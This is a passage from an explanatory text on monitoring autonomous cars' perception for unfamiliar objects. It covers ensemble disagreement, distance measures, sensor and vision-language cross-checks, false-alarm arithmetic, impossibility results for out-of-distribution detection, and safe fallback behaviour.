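### Ensembles and distances

An ensemble is a group of networks that engineers train separately for the same task. Its members may disagree about an unfamiliar object, because they learned different things from the same examples. The usual calculation splits the uncertainty in their average prediction into two parts:

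total uncertainty = average uncertainty within each network + disagreement between networks

The first part is meant to capture ambiguity in the image, and the second to capture epistemic uncertainty. With two networks and two labels, each part can range from 0 to 1 bit. The cases below are invented.

| Image | Network A | Network B | Within each network | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A blurred figure | 50% pedestrian | 50% pedestrian | 1 bit | 0 |
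| A rickshaw | 100% pedestrian | 100% car | 0 | 1 bit |
| A kangaroo | 99% pedestrian | 99% pedestrian | 0.08 bits | 0 |

The ensemble flags the rickshaw as unfamiliar but not the kangaroo, because both networks rely on the same misleading feature. Li and colleagues add that more training data can make the problem worse, because the predictions of the plausible versions of a model become more alike, even for kinds of objects that were not in the data. In their demonstration, a simple model trained to recognise airplanes, dogs and trucks became worse at detecting anything else as its training set grew. An ensemble of five networks also needs about five times as much computing as a single network.

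Other monitors measure how far an image is from the training data. They compare the network's internal features, a list of numbers *x* that describes the image, with the average features *μ* of each known class. A common measure is the Mahalanobis distance *d*:

*d*<sup>2</sup> = (*x* − *μ*)<sup>T</sup> *Σ*<sup>−1</sup> (*x* − *μ*)

Here *Σ* describes how much the features normally vary, so a deviation counts for less in a direction where familiar images also vary widely. The monitor flags any image that is far from every class.

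Detecting unfamiliar objects by their features fails when the network has not learned the features that distinguish them from familiar ones. Li and colleagues trained a network on airplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. The network's features for dogs almost entirely overlapped with those for cats. Given one dog and one familiar image, the distance measure rated the dog as less familiar 54% of the time, barely better than chance. Even when the network has learned useful features, an engineer cannot tell in advance which they are. Keeping only the most useful ones improved detection considerably, but the features that worked best for one kind of unfamiliar image made the monitor worse at detecting other kinds.

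One approach is to train the network with an extra label, "anything else". Li and colleagues tried this with keyboards and porcupines as the known classes, and cups and skyscrapers as examples of anything else. The network correctly put bottles and cans in the extra class, but not hamsters or mice, which are more like porcupines. The extra label works if engineers can collect examples similar to the unfamiliar objects they expect the system to meet, which is least likely on open roads.

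Another approach trains the network to give low-confidence predictions on a large set of strange images. In one test, this reduced accuracy on familiar objects in altered conditions by more than 10%. That makes it a poor choice for a car, which should recognise a snow-covered pedestrian as a pedestrian rather than report something unfamiliar.

### Second opinions from sensors and language models

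A monitor can also compare the classifier's output with an independent source. If the lidar measures a solid surface 30 metres ahead and the camera software reports an empty road, the disagreement is a warning even if neither can identify the object. This extends the redundancy that engineers already use to guard against broken parts. Pinto (2023), in *Analysis and Design of Uncertain Cyber-Physical Systems*, gives the example of the Boeing 777's primary control system, which uses different processors and compilers so that one fault does not affect every channel.

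Comparing sensors would probably catch the white lorry against the low sun. However, it produces false alarms when working sensors respond to different things. Steam from a drain, for example, may register as solid on lidar and barely appear on radar. Comparing sensors also misses any danger for which they give matching readings, such as a flooded road that the car detects and then drives into.

Large vision-language models can provide a second check on a car's perception system. They are trained on huge collections of images and text, which include many objects missing from the car's own list of labels, such as kangaroos. One type of monitor uses such a model to compute how well a camera frame matches written descriptions, such as "an animal on the road". Another prompts the model to describe anything unusual ahead.

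They can still overlook a small object, describe one that is not there or change their answer when someone rewords the prompt. False reassurance can do more harm than no answer, as when Waymo's remote agent told a car that a school bus had no active signals. Their answers may also come too late. If an answer takes two seconds, a car travels 28 metres in that time at 50 km/h and 67 metres at 120 km/h. Such a monitor is therefore better suited to distant roadworks than to a child stepping into the road.

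Broad training also leaves some gaps in a model's ability to tell familiar images from unfamiliar ones. Li and colleagues tested a large vision model, without a language component, that had learned from images across the internet. They had a second program use the model's features to separate the two kinds of image, and gave it labelled examples of both, which no real monitor has. The program still scored more than five points below 100%, on a scale where 50% is guessing.

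### Needless stops per hour

A threshold that accepts 95% of familiar images flags the other 5% as unfamiliar. A camera that takes ten frames a second produces 36,000 images an hour, so if all of them were familiar, the system would wrongly flag about 1,800.

| Familiar frames wrongly flagged | Alarms per hour at 10 frames a second | Alarms per hour at 30 frames a second |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1,800 | 5,400 |
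| 1% | 360 | 1,080 |
| 0.1% | 36 | 108 |
| 0.001% | 0.36 | 1.08 |

If the monitor wrongly flagged 5% of frames at ten frames a second, it would give the car a false reason to stop every two seconds on average. The acceptance criterion in the earlier taxi example allowed one needless hard braking in 5,000 hours. If every false alarm caused one, the monitor could wrongly flag only one frame in 180 million.

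Engineers can require several flagged frames in a row before the car reacts, but successive frames show nearly the same scene, so an odd shadow that triggers one alarm will probably trigger the next. Suppose the monitor still flags 5% of frames, but each flagged frame has a 90% chance of being followed by another. The alarms then come in about 180 bursts an hour, and roughly 118 of these last for at least five frames. A car that waits for five flagged frames would therefore still stop about twice a minute, compared with about once in 90 hours if errors in successive frames were independent. Waiting for the fifth frame also delays the reaction by 0.4 seconds, during which a car at 120 km/h travels 13 metres.

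Most alarms would be false even with a much better monitor, because unfamiliar scenes are rare. If one frame in 10,000 shows something unfamiliar, and the monitor flags 40% of those frames and 5% of the rest, only about one alarm in 1,250 is genuine. A remote operator will soon learn to ignore these alarms.

### When no algorithm can succeed

Fang, Li and colleagues (2022) asked in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* whether a better algorithm could solve the problem in general. They call detection learnable if some training method, given enough familiar examples, can get arbitrarily close to the best result its type of model can achieve. The same method must do this for every combination of familiar and unfamiliar inputs under consideration.

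If every combination of familiar and unfamiliar inputs is possible, detecting the unfamiliar ones is provably not learnable except by a trivial type of model. The training examples contain no information about unfamiliar inputs, so the same examples are consistent with situations that require opposite answers. The clearest obstacle is overlap between familiar and unfamiliar inputs. If a stripe of sunlight and a painted lane marking can produce the same camera image, no rule that uses only that image can classify both correctly.

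Ruling out overlap is not always enough. For the neural networks that Fang and colleagues studied, detection without overlap is learnable only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital images meet this condition, but the number of images that a camera with a million pixels and 256 levels for each of three colours can produce has about seven million digits, and the theorem guarantees success only as the training set grows without limit. In *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, Fang, Li and Liu (2024) extend the theory to the measures that researchers commonly use to evaluate monitors, and again prove several impossibility results.

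Fang and colleagues also show that detection can be learnable, with a suitable model, when every unfamiliar input is at least some minimum distance from every familiar one. *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) confirms that keeping the two groups separate is not enough in general, but gives further conditions that make detection learnable. One is a minimum gap between the groups. Another is that probability changes smoothly across inputs.

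Because there is a gap between familiar and unfamiliar inputs, a system can accept an input only if its distance from some training example is smaller than the gap. This rule never accepts an unfamiliar input, and it rejects fewer familiar ones as the training examples fill the space. Filling it can take a great many examples. If an image had only ten relevant features, and each needed ten examples to cover its range, covering every combination would take ten billion examples.

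These proofs concern guarantees, and a monitor without one may still detect most unfamiliar objects, such as kangaroos. Garov and Chaudhuri say that existing methods work reasonably well in practice, perhaps because real data have helpful properties such as a gap. In driving, however, that assumption is weakest in the cases that matter most, because an unfamiliar object often causes trouble by looking familiar, as when a white lorry resembles the sky. A carnival float is much easier to detect, but a car doesn't need the alarm if it treats the float as a large vehicle and follows it at a safe distance.

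### Catching only what would cause harm

The float suggests a less ambitious aim, which is for a monitor to catch only the unfamiliar inputs that would lead the car to do something dangerous. If the classifier labels a kangaroo a pedestrian and the car brakes, the wrong label does no harm. Like the brake that reacts to anything solid, the monitor could ignore labels and check only that the planned path is clear for at least the car's stopping distance.

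Checking the path avoids some of the objections. Li and colleagues show that confidence and distance are poor tests of whether an image is unfamiliar, but a path check doesn't require such a test. It can also catch dangerous mistakes about familiar things, which a perfect novelty detector would miss. Most of the robotaxi failures described earlier involved familiar things, including school buses and roadworks.

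The monitor depends on somebody defining "dangerous" in advance. A check for solid objects would not stop a car from entering deep water or driving past a school bus. Engineers could add a rule for each, but not for kinds of harm they have never considered. The monitor also needs its own source of information, or it will repeat the camera software's mistake about the lorry.

The car can also match its response to the strength of the evidence. A weak alarm might justify slowing from 50 to 40 km/h, which reduces the energy of a crash by 36% and does little harm if the alarm is false. The car could then brake hard only when a second sensor confirms an obstacle. This makes a high false-alarm rate easier to tolerate, though a taxi that slowed down twice a minute would still annoy the drivers behind it.

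### Whether stopping is safe

All these monitors depend on the vehicle having something safe to do after an alarm. On a quiet city street, a controlled stop is usually safe, although robotaxis that stopped in the wrong place have blocked fire crews and ambulances. On a motorway, a stationary car is a serious hazard. A driver approaching at 120 km/h who takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes hard at 7 m/s<sup>2</sup> needs about 130 metres to stop. If fog triggered the alarm, that driver may not see the car until they are much closer than that.

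Pulling onto the hard shoulder is better, but the car has to find a gap in the traffic and check that the shoulder is empty, using the perception that the monitor has just flagged as possibly unreliable. The Cruise taxi that dragged a pedestrian was trying to reach the roadside. It may therefore be safer for a car to continue slowly with its hazard lights on until it reaches an exit, provided it can still follow its lane.

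A useful design rule for such cases, from *Analogue-digital systems with modes of physical behaviour*, is that software should enter a mode of operation only if it can also leave that mode in an orderly way. For a motorway stop, this means deciding beforehand how the car will rejoin the traffic or who will collect it. According to the paper, however, measurement errors or unexpected behaviour may sometimes leave only imperfect choices.

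An aeroplane has to keep moving to stay in the air, and over an ocean it may be hours from the nearest runway, so its fallback must be able to fly it for that long. The fallback is usually a simpler control program or a pilot. A pilot who is unsure of an approach can climb away and try again, and an automatic landing system could do the same after an alarm. But the system may encounter the same unfamiliar scene on the second approach, and fuel limits the number of attempts. Small drones can hover or land, though choosing a landing place still requires perception.

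The fallback is much easier when the system only gives advice. If the neural network that suggests a cruising altitude receives an input outside its design domain, the software can withhold the suggestion and the pilot can choose the altitude. A false alarm then wastes a little fuel at most, so engineers can make the monitor far more sensitive than they could in a car that brakes at every alarm.
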